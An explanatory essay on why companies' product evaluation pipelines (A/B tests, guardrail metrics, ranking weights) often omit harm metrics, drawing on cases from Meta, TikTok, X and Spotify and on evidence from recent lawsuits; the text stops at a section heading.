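# Why companies' product evaluations leave out harm, and what has made them measure it

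## How a product change is tested and approved

Companies that run large online products rarely release a change to everyone at once. An engineer who wants to reorder the posts in a feed or replace the model behind a chatbot first has to show colleagues that the change is an improvement. The evaluation pipeline is the sequence of tests and reviews a change goes through before and after release. Most of the numbers it produces are utility metrics, which measure how much people use a product, how much they like it or how often it succeeds at its task. A harm metric measures damage or unwanted experiences, for users or anyone else, such as how often users see bullying or how often a shopping agent makes an unauthorised purchase. A change can do well on every utility metric and still make a harm metric worse, so it matters whether anyone checks the harm metric before release and what happens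 if it has worsened.

### How a feed decides what to show

Much of what outsiders know about these tests concerns recommender systems, the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, streaming services and online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, so its operator has to specify in advance what a good selection is. Besides keeping out bad content such as falsehoods, the operator of a news recommender has to decide which true stories to put first.

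Most large platforms settle it by predicting what the user will do. Meta describes the process for Facebook's Feed in four steps. The system gathers the posts a person could see from friends, groups and pages, minus those flagged for breaking the rules. It collects thousands of signals about the posts and the person. More than 100 models then turn the signals into predictions, such as how likely this person is to comment on this post, and the system combines the predictions into one relevance score that fixes the order. At its simplest the score is a weighted sum:

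score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

Here P(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post, and each weight w is a number the company chooses. The full formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

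X, formerly Twitter, publishes the weights it uses to rank posts. In August 2026, according to Social Media Today, a like counted for 0.5, a reply for about 5 and a copied link for about 20, while a tap on "not interested" counted for −43 and a report for −234. Suppose one post is about a village fair and another insults a local politician, and the system predicts a 10% chance that a user will like either. It predicts a 2% chance that the user will reply to the fair post and a 6% chance for the insult, which also has a 0.1% chance of being reported. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the fair post 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the insult 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.234 = 0.116, so the insult ranks lower.

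Now an engineer doubles the weight on replies to 10. The fair's score rises to 0.25 and the insult's to 0.416, so the insult goes on top, although nobody changed the penalty for reports. The ranking depends only on the ratios between weights, which are easy to overlook. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026, notes that the "not interested" penalty had grown to −55.72 since August. But the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty had shrunk from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

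The choice of which actions to predict matters as much as the weights. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. Arvind Narayanan approved of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, because people pause over plenty of trash that they would never repost. X's January 2026 code does include time spent dwelling on a post, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The negative terms cover only the viewer's own displeasure. If a post harasses someone and its audience enjoys it, nobody in that audience is likely to report it, so its score hardly falls.

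A chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes new answers rather than ranking existing items in a feed. Its developer builds in an objective during training by rewarding answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. An agent is a model that also acts, for instance by running code or paying for an order, and its obvious utility metric is the share of tasks it completes. A user can scroll past a bad recommendation, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have spent the user's money.

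### What companies measure, and at which level

Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a comment, or a minute watched. Retention is how many users keep coming back, usually counted as daily or monthly active users. The two often rise together, but they are different targets. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, while company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for a little more retention.

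An item's quality score, such as its score for toxicity, spam, nudity or informativeness, is the same no matter who sees the item, and has a clear good or bad direction. Paid raters assign some of these scores, classifiers trained on the raters' labels assign others, and some come from fixed rules. Adding up the toxicity scores of everything users see gives a harm metric. It is less clear that a clickbait score measures harm, since clickbait mostly wastes people's time.

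Companies also survey users. An item-level survey asks about one post, such as whether it was "worth your time". Only a small random share of users gets the question, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop put their typical correlation with real answers at around 0.2. A user-level survey asks about the experience as a whole. Meta's TRIPS (the "tracking reach of integrity problems survey") asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a survey can pick up harassment that classifiers miss, partly because whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it.

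Any of these can serve as a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, though improving it is not the change's goal. Companies commonly set guardrails on crashes and loading times.

"Facebook maximises engagement" can therefore mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective, which they call topline, holdback, launch and value function objectives.

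| Level | What it governs | Utility example | Harm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the company or a team sets out to achieve | Daily active users | Prevalence: the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content |
| Holdout goal | How a team's work looks after 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users | Change in the bullying that users report |
| Launch criterion | Whether a change ships after a test of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks | Change in views of harmful posts |
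| Term in the ranking formula | Which post a user sees next | Predicted probability of a click | Predicted probability that a post breaks the rules, with a negative weight |

Their version of the table includes some measure of quality at all four levels, alongside clicks, impressions and active users. A company could therefore use harm metrics at every level, but a harm metric at one level need not have a counterpart at the others. For example, a company can set a goal for the prevalence of harm and still judge each launch by clicks.

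### From the offline test to the holdout

Suppose an engineer at an invented platform proposes doubling the weight that its ranking gives to replies. The engineer first tests the change offline by rerunning stored sessions with the new weight, looking at which posts would have moved up, and checking whether users replied to those posts or hid them at the time. This is quick and exposes no user to the change. But the logs hold reactions only to posts that the old ranking showed. If that ranking already pushed down low-quality posts, the ones users did see were shown because their predicted engagement was unusually high, so they don't represent the rest.

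Developers test a chat model by grading its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and an agent by giving it tasks on a simulated computer and counting how many it completes. They may follow these offline tests with a trial on real users. OpenAI has used both offline tests and user trials for ChatGPT.

The trial is an A/B test, in which the company gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that does not get it. On content platforms, the test typically runs for one to two weeks. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 such tests in a year on the mobile home screen alone. In the two divisions that run about 80% of Spotify's experiments, roughly 12% of experiments find an improvement.

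A test yields many numbers at once, and someone has to turn them into a decision. Few companies publish how they do it. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* sets out the default rule there, which recommends shipping only if all of the following hold:

- At least one success metric, a measure the change is supposed to improve, has improved.
- Every guardrail metric has stayed within its limit.
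- No metric under watch shows evidence of getting worse.
- The experiment itself ran properly, for example with users split between the groups as planned.

The second condition, the guardrail, requires the team to show that a change is acceptable, while the third, the deterioration test, fails a change only when the data show that it made things worse. An A/B test gives an estimate with a range of uncertainty around it, and to pass a guardrail, the whole range has to lie on the safe side of the limit. A noisy metric will therefore tend to fail as a guardrail but pass a deterioration test, and each added guardrail calls for a larger experiment. Spotify checks certain "critical business metrics" for deterioration in every experiment. There is no statistical reason that a harm metric couldn't be one of them.

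The results then go to a launch review, where the team and its managers decide whether to ship the change, drop it or rework it. They can depart from the rule. A test is launch-blocking if failing it stops a release, and a guardrail may or may not be launch-blocking in practice. Spotify says that when a guardrail worsens, the team has to decide what to do, and that the loss is sometimes acceptable given the gain elsewhere. The company says it rolls back 42% of experiments, including both changes that improved nothing and changes whose guardrail losses outweighed their gains.

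After release, some companies keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the older version for months or years. Comparing this group with other users shows effects that build up slowly, and the comparison can include measures of harm. In 2020, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not its prevalence. However, a holdout usually covers many changes at once, so a bad result does not show which one caused it, and by then everyone else already has the changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (March 2025) calls for platforms to run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the results, and disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

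### One launch, decided four ways

Suppose 100 million people use the invented platform for half an hour each day, and each sees 200 posts. Of those 20 billion daily views, one in a thousand, or 20 million, is of a post that breaks the company's rules against harmful content. The A/B test of the doubled reply weight shows that giving everyone the change would raise time spent by 1%, or 18 seconds per person, and views of harmful posts by 5%, to 21 million a day. If people also see 1% more posts in the extra time, prevalence goes from 0.100% to 0.104%. A report that rounds to two decimals would print 0.10% before and after the change.

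If nobody has measured harmful views, the reviewers see that the success metric is up, find no sign of crashes or slow loading, and ship the change. Nobody at the meeting knows that the 18 seconds come with a million more harmful views a day.

If the dashboard shows harmful views but sets no limit on them, reviewers see +5% beside +1%. Somebody may object, but nobody has decided beforehand how large an increase is too large, the team has a target for time spent, and a rise from 0.100% to 0.104% looks small. Whether the change ships then depends on who attends the review and how hard they argue.

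Suppose instead that harmful views are a guardrail with a limit of 2%. If the range around the 5% estimate runs from 3% to 7%, the change fails and does not ship unless someone with the authority to do so waives the limit. With a limit of 10%, the same change would have passed. If the estimate were noisier, with a range from −4% to +14%, the change would also fail the 2% guardrail, even though a deterioration test would have let it through. The limit therefore largely determines whether a change passes, and the company sets it before knowing what any particular launch would gain. Spotify advises that a guardrail which never fires "isn't measuring the right thing".

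A company can also limit how much revenue its safety work may cost. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes a Reuters investigation of November 2025, which reported that in the first half of that year Meta did not allow the team vetting questionable advertisers to take actions that could cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone disputed this and described the figure as a revenue projection, not a hard limit. If the documents are right, Meta restricted how much the team could do to reduce harm from advertising in order to protect revenue.

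The last possibility is to change the ranking. The engineer adds a term for the predicted probability that a post is harmful, with a weight of −10. If a classifier gives the insulting post a 3% probability, its score drops by 0.3, from 0.416 to 0.116, and the village fair post, at 0.25, ranks first again. A new A/B test might then show time spent up by 0.7% and harmful views unchanged, and the change ships with a smaller gain. Unlike a launch review, the new term affects every post each time someone opens the feed. But it lowers the scores of harmful posts without capping harm, so a post that draws enough replies will still rise. If another engineer later raises a positive weight, the penalty becomes relatively weaker, and only a harm metric in the launch test would show the effect.

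In these four versions of the launch, harm is either unmeasured, measured without effect, or measured and decisive. A measurement has no effect if the company would have done the same whatever the number had been. It is decisive if some realistic result would have stopped the launch or altered the product. The label a company gives a metric does not settle which case applies, because a dashboard figure can be decisive if someone argues well, and a guardrail that managers waive every time has no effect. The record of what the company did when the number got worse is better evidence.

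There are four competing explanations for why harm so often stays in the first two states. The first is that a company that measured harm at launch would have to give up profitable changes, or at least admit the harm they do. The second, given by the companies themselves, is that they do measure harm, in separate safety teams and reports, and that a launch test is the wrong place to look for it. The third is that many harms are too rare or too slow for a two-week experiment to detect. The fourth is that teams inherited their tools from people who wanted to count clicks, and that the staff who study harm work in a different part of the company from the staff who decide what ships.

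## The view that harm is left out because measuring it would cost money

Former employees, state prosecutors and campaigners mostly blame money for the missing harm metrics. Measuring harm is often cheap, since a platform that runs hundreds of A/B tests a year can add another metric to the report. The expense comes later, when a change that would have raised time spent fails its test because of that metric, or when someone outside the company asks why such a change passed.

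*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) is a response by the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, to Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. In it, Katharina Kopp argues that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and that it sells young people's attention. She puts the settlement at roughly ten days of profit a year for ten years, which she considers too little to change Meta's calculation.

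Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, gives a narrower example in his written answers to a Senate committee, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He says Meta does not invest in finding out users' real ages because it would then probably have to remove many accounts, and engagement would fall. He says a research director told him this explicitly. Without reliable ages, no metric of harm to children can be reliable.

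### Paying for one task out of two

A company can leave harm out of its evaluations even if nobody there wants users harmed. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1991 paper on employees with several tasks. An employer can reward only what it can measure. If it pays more for a measurable task, the employee works harder at it, partly by taking time from the others.

An engineer might divide 40 hours a week between making a feed more engaging and making it less harmful. If g hours of growth work produce √g units of growth and h hours of safety work produce √h units of harm reduction, the first hours on either task achieve the most. An engineer who cares equally about both, and gets no bonus, maximises √g + √h by spending 20 hours on each. If the company then offers a bonus for growth, the only result it measures, growth might become worth three times as much to the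 engineer. The engineer would then maximise 3√g + √h by spending 36 hours on growth and 4 on safety.

| | Hours on growth | Hours on safety | Growth | Harm reduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Bonus for growth | 36 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The company's reports show that growth is up by a third, but they don't show that harm reduction has fallen by more than half. If the two results matter equally to the company, the bonus has made it worse off, and the engineer would have to work 50 hours a week to bring the total back to 8.9. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position may do best with a weak bonus or none.

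On the argument so far, leaving out the harm metric is a mistake by the employer. To show that the company has a motive for leaving it out, the critics must also assume that most of the harm falls on others. Suppose a unit of harm reduction is worth only a fifth as much to the company as a unit of growth. The company then gets 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 without the bonus and 6.0 + 0.4 = 6.4 with the bonus. It now gains from rewarding growth alone, although the company and its users together are still worse off.

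Sattizahn's description of Meta resembles the first half of this model. He writes that product teams cut decisions into very small pieces, measure each over a short period and choose whatever raises engagement. He also writes that the success of safety staff should not be tied to engagement metrics. In the model, nobody can measure the second task, but Facebook staff did measure harm, and the documents show what happened to their measurements.

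### Facebook's reshare term

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing, and presented the change as good for users' well-being. The company turned meaningful social interactions, or MSI, into a score. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described it in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty.

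The ranking also rewarded posts it expected to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshared material. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised, a number of participants from the industry had also found that heavily shared posts tended to be of low quality, especially those with long share chains or a high predicted number of later interactions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis, in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale.

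Facebook's staff proposed removing the reshare term. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the company did so for posts about politics and health in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed a wider version to Zuckerberg. She wrote in a memo on the meeting that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts, according to a later *Journal* report that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

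The memo is one manager's account of what her boss said, but the decision rule it describes is unusually clear. Evidence of less harm could get a change tested and, for some subjects, shipped. A general launch depended on MSI, which the company had introduced in the name of well-being.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone disputed the larger charge, telling the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That may well be true, but it is irrelevant to whether Facebook should have kept the reshare term after its staff saw its effects.

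### The "bad for the world" trial

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2020, which found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, drew more "bad" answers and fewer "good" answers than average.

Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* in November 2020 that a team at Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and placed those posts lower in the feed. In the first test, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. According to the internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in "sessions", Facebook's term for visits. The team then tried a second version that demoted more posts, but each less strongly. More of the bad posts stayed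 in people's feeds, visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved that version.

The survey measured harm and led Facebook to ship a change. But Facebook made the change only as strong as it could without reducing the number of visits, and it turned down further reductions in harm.

A more innocent explanation for the fall in visits may be that the strong demotion made the feed worse. Models predict survey answers only roughly, so it would also have buried many posts that people were glad to see. To tell the two explanations apart, Facebook would have had to ask the people who visited less often whether they were better or worse off, and the published account doesn't mention any such question.

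### TikTok's screen-time tool

TikTok tested safety tools that remind users to stop after a daily limit, take breaks and go to sleep. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what TikTok and Meta tell European regulators about such tools with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok's head of research and development wrote that the company could accept a 5% drop in "stay time" among minors and excessive users. Product teams then tracked the tools against that figure and against retention, calling both "guardrail metrics".

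In this test, a utility metric limited how much a safety feature could reduce use, so a tool that halved the time teenagers spent on TikTok at night could have failed because of that reduction. A harm guardrail would instead limit how much a growth feature could hurt users.

One in ten users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that a 5% cut would reduce that by 12 minutes, to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. TikTok staff labelled use of six hours or more a day "objective harmful usage", and for someone at six hours the 5% limit allowed a cut of 18 minutes. One employee pointed out that these users also saw advertising, so the tools might reduce revenue.

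Estimates of how much the tools reduced use differ. An expert witness for the plaintiffs, citing TikTok's A/B tests, puts the reduction in minors' use at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. NPR, reading badly redacted passages of Kentucky's lawsuit in October 2024, reported a fall from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The figures may come from different tests or different groups of users. Another internal analysis found that users whom TikTok predicted to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours, or 104 minutes, a day. A 10-minute cut would reduce their use by nearly 10%, almost twice the limit. Either the larger figure comes from heavier users, or TikTok enforced the limit less strictly than the documents suggest. Even with the larger reduction, the heaviest users would still have spent more than three and a half hours a day on the app.

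According to NPR, TikTok judged the tool by whether it improved "public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. If so, the tool could have met TikTok's goal without reducing the time teenagers spent on the app.

TikTok could also see which tools people used. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77 to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which was on by default. About 1.5% had turned on screen-time breaks, and 0.7 to 1.8% had sleep reminders. According to one internal document, minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time voluntarily, which is a strong reason not to leave the choice to them.

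TikTok told NPR that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to default time limits and other protections it had introduced voluntarily. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that some of the documents predate newer safety features.

### Time-spent targets in the 2026 trials

If a company sets its staff a target for time spent on its product, any safety change that lowers time spent conflicts with that target. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent. Reuters reported that at the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. He replied that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach. The emails prove only that the old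 goals existed. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, recounts that in March the jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming the young plaintiff.

The argument in New Mexico was over whether long use is harmful. In recorded testimony reported by Lee (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told jurors that he did not believe the latest science suggests social media platforms are addictive. If he is right, a target for minutes of use is an ordinary commercial goal, like a shop's target for visitor numbers. But Meta has its own category of "problematic use". According to an internal Instagram presentation quoted by Chapman and Steinberg, 11.7% of American teenage users, about 1.5 million people, showed at least one late-night sign of it.

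At the Oakland trial, where 29 states were suing Meta, prosecutors showed how a company can protect the time users spend on its product without setting a target for it. According to an internal document from 2023 described by MLex (2026), Instagram's tools against problematic use were mostly opt-in "due to constraints to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and this had not worked. "Ecosystem" here apparently means use of the app as a whole. Instagram also limited which users it told about the tools and how often. Only 33% of teenagers knew of "Take a Break". According to Chapman and Steinberg, Meta had correctly forecast that 99% would not use the opt-in version.

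Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri objected to being questioned about a single feature when Meta had launched many. Meta made "Take a Break" a default for teenagers in 2024, when it introduced separate teen accounts. This shows that the constraint was not permanent and that the company could have changed the default earlier.

### Research as evidence in court

Harm research can also cost a company money through lawsuits. Plaintiffs in an American court can demand a company's internal documents, and a study that finds harm suggests that the product does damage and shows that the company knew. A company that never ran the study has no such document to hand over. The research that creates the most legal risk is also the most useful for a launch review, because it is specific to one feature, clearly dated and presented to the people who decide whether to launch.

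In September 2021, while the press was reporting on Haugen's documents, Zuckerberg asked Meta's senior managers whether the company should stop researching mental-health harms to its users, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026).

Meta continued the research under closer legal review. Sattizahn says lawyers told him some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and that they edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. Savage (2025), another former researcher, complains mainly that legal reviews delayed projects that product teams expected quickly. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that he and his fellow whistleblowers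 carried out many of those studies, and that the number means little if their design avoids collecting data on actual harm.

The Oakland jury saw a clearer case from July 2023, when at least six lawyers cut material from slides that Instagram's teen well-being team was preparing for Mosseri. The cuts included a finding that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times. These harm metrics had already been calculated and split by age. A member of the team guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

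Mosseri told the court that he had not known about this and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, testified that after material was cut from the start of the slides, the team put it back in later on, and that the meeting led to the new teen accounts. If that is accurate, the lawyers weakened the evidence but did not stop the decision it was meant to support.

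In October 2026 a court released more documents, which Meta had withheld as confidential legal advice. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes researchers who complained that the legal department was "trying to block or redesign" a study of young people's social and emotional lives, run with the University of Chicago. They asked whether lawyers would approve the study if it included only questions about social support and positive outcomes, and whether it could avoid dealing with Facebook and Instagram use specifically. They also understood that the lawyers would not approve any study that followed people over time.

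O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, infers that the lawyers feared what the study might find. The researchers' questions are consistent with this, but they show what staff thought the lawyers would accept, not the lawyers' reasons. Another plan in the same release concerns product tests more directly. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Meta hoped to shape an assessment by the US National Academies of Sciences. If that failed, it planned to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". Research with that exclusion could examine teenagers and social media in general without testing features such as autoplay or like counts.

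The Chicago study seems to have gone ahead in some form, since Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends) was also a partnership with the university. The project found that parental supervision and time limits had little effect on children's use. American Bazaar reports that it came up in testimony at the Los Angeles trial, and Meta's lawyers had said that such research could end up in front of a jury.

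Meta had abandoned other work before Haugen's leak. In 2020, according to a court filing described in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm*, a study called Project Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and attributed the result to bad press about the company, though staff privately told its head of public policy that the findings were valid. Its spokesman later told Reuters that the method was flawed. Participants in such a study know they have given something up, and those who have read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, but that is a reason to run a better study.

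Facebook researchers also proposed an audit of features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. According to a planning document, the audit might improve well-being but might also reduce engagement. Egypt Independent reports that the company never carried it out, but the article does not establish that the possible loss of engagement was the reason.

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta analyst gave a Tennessee jury a different reason for secrecy. He said outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent published research, as he thought they had after the 2021 leak. That is a reason to keep research inside the company, but not to cut it from slides meant for the head of Instagram.

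### Selected documents and missing launches

In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta argues that plaintiffs' lawyers "selectively cited" its documents, and that blaming teenagers' mental health on social media alone ignores school pressure, money troubles and much else. The second argument is about how much harm the products do, but the first is about the evidence for the profit explanation, and it has some force. Lawyers suing a company look for launches where it put growth ahead of safety. They have no reason to exhibit a launch that was stopped because of a harm metric, and their exhibits don't show whether a few bad decisions were picked from ten or ten thousand.

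Meeting notes can also mislead because people in meetings propose many things that never happen. Some of the October 2026 documents record Meta executives discussing how to turn academics against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic. The notes apparently mention the statistician Andrew Gelman, but Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, points out that Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about it.

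Companies also seem to give up some engagement on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms put substantial weight on the quality of posts, which implies a loss of engagement at least in the short run. Many in the industry believe this brings users back in the long run. If they are right, a company that cared only about profit would want at least some harm metrics, and it should be able to identify which ones with long-run experiments.

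The profit explanation is most convincing where the documents record a trade-off and a choice, as with the "bad for the world" trial and TikTok's 5% limit. But in both cases the company had measured what it was giving up, so the documents are better evidence of why companies gave harm less weight than of why they didn't measure it. The fear of lawsuits accounts more directly for missing measurements, though the evidence for it comes almost entirely from one company, most of it after 2021. Learning how often either motive decides a launch would require a company's complete record of proposed changes, including those it dropped, with the harm and engagement results for each.

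## The companies' view that harm is already measured separately

Companies reply that a launch test only has to measure whether people value a change, because separate teams write the rules on harmful content, enforce them and publish figures on how much gets through. If this division of labour works, the lack of a harm metric in a particular test matters less.

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) make this case at length in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. Three of the four authors worked at Meta, which also gives money to Lawfare, the site that published the article. They argue that when people choose to engage with a post, they probably get something out of it, and that news organisations count views and clicks for the same reason. Other information can correct engagement data when it is misleading. For example, people click on clickbait but say in surveys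 that it wasn't worth their time, so Instagram uses the survey answers in its ranking.

Harmful content comes under separate rules. Instagram's Community Guidelines set out what nobody may post. Its stricter Recommendation Guidelines set out what Instagram tries not to recommend to people who don't follow the account that posted it, however much engagement it would attract. Instagram also ranks posts lower if they probably break the rules, before a reviewer has looked at them.

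Much of this is reasonable. A long comment does carry information about what someone values, and an engineer testing a new ranking is badly placed to decide what counts as hate speech. A rule also covers every feature, while a launch test examines one change. Arcamona and colleagues add that Instagram has a commercial reason to enforce its rules, because it needs users to have good experiences and advertisers to feel safe. They accept that relying too heavily on engagement can encourage sensationalist or poor content, and count on the safety teams to keep the harmful part of it away from users. Meta mainly judges those teams by prevalence.

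### How Meta computes prevalence

To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views, has people label what was on the screen, and calculates the share that broke the rules. If reviewers label 100,000 views and find hate speech in 50 of them, its prevalence is 0.05%. Hate speech depends on language and culture, so Meta sends its samples to reviewers who work in different languages and regions, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020).

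Meta counts views because a post does more damage when more people see it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) points out that a hateful post seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Facebook's other figures are less informative. It acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, but that number could rise because people post more hate or because detection improves. Of the hate speech it removed, the share its systems found before anyone reported it had risen from 23.6% to over 97% by October 2021. Facebook (2021) concedes that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and calls prevalence its most important metric.

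Facebook first published a prevalence figure for hate speech in November 2020. Civil rights groups had organised an advertising boycott that summer, and The Jakarta Post (2020) reports that the company agreed to disclose the metric and submit to an independent audit. The first figure was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Glenday's *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement* (2021) reports a fall to about 6 in the company's May 2021 report. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) gives 5 for the second quarter of that year and 3 for the third. Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide* gives 2 for the third quarter of 2023 and shows the figure steady since early 2022.

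The latest edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of 2026 and reports noticeable changes only for nudity and graphic violence, so the hate-speech figure has apparently stayed low. YouTube publishes a similar rate for videos that break its rules.

The figure depends on what the rules forbid and on how reviewers apply them. Meta (2022) describes an assessment of its controls over how it collects, combines and reports the data. Such checks can catch a faulty calculation, but they can't show whether the rules cover what hurts people.

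Reviewers' training also affects measured prevalence. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in training and review. Meta also announced in that report that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to better enforcement using language models, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the new way of measuring.

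If retraining reviewers can change the published figure by about half, the figure can't reliably show the effect of small product changes. This is a reason to measure prevalence in the A/B tests run before launch, which would largely avoid the problem because the same reviewers could label posts from both groups at the same time.

### The turn to wrongful removals in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech on its platforms, and its reports began to stress a different error, the removal of posts that broke no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes the exceptions, violent content and bullying.

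Later that year Meta introduced "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Wrongful removal harms people who lose a post or an account, and they have good reason to want it measured. But a company can raise precision by removing less. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, for a precision of 90%. If it instead removes only the 200 clearest cases, 10 of them wrongly, precision rises to 95%, but 710 posts that it would have correctly removed stay up. The company needs to measure prevalence to detect this, because precision covers only the posts it removes.

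Critics doubt that Meta's prevalence metric captures the hate speech users see. Meta's global policy director told an Australian royal commission that prevalence had stayed low since the change. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook had cut its removals of hate speech by 79% with little or no effect on prevalence. The institute infers that either users would never have seen the removed posts, or the metric misses much of the hate speech they do see. A third possibility is that some posts no longer count as hate speech, because Meta loosened its rules at the same time. Prevalence could then stay flat while users saw more of what the old rules called hate speech.

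The institute prefers to count views per person. It calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see about 577,000 pieces of hate speech a year, or nearly six each. It also gives a worldwide total of 5.8 billion views for more than 3 billion users, but at nearly six each the total would be over 17 billion.

A global average can also hide harm to a small group. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a jump in threats and abuse aimed at American lawmakers after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both statements can be true, because on the invented platform with 20 billion views a day, an extra million daily views of abuse aimed at a few hundred politicians would raise prevalence by only 0.005 percentage points.

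### What users said when Meta asked them

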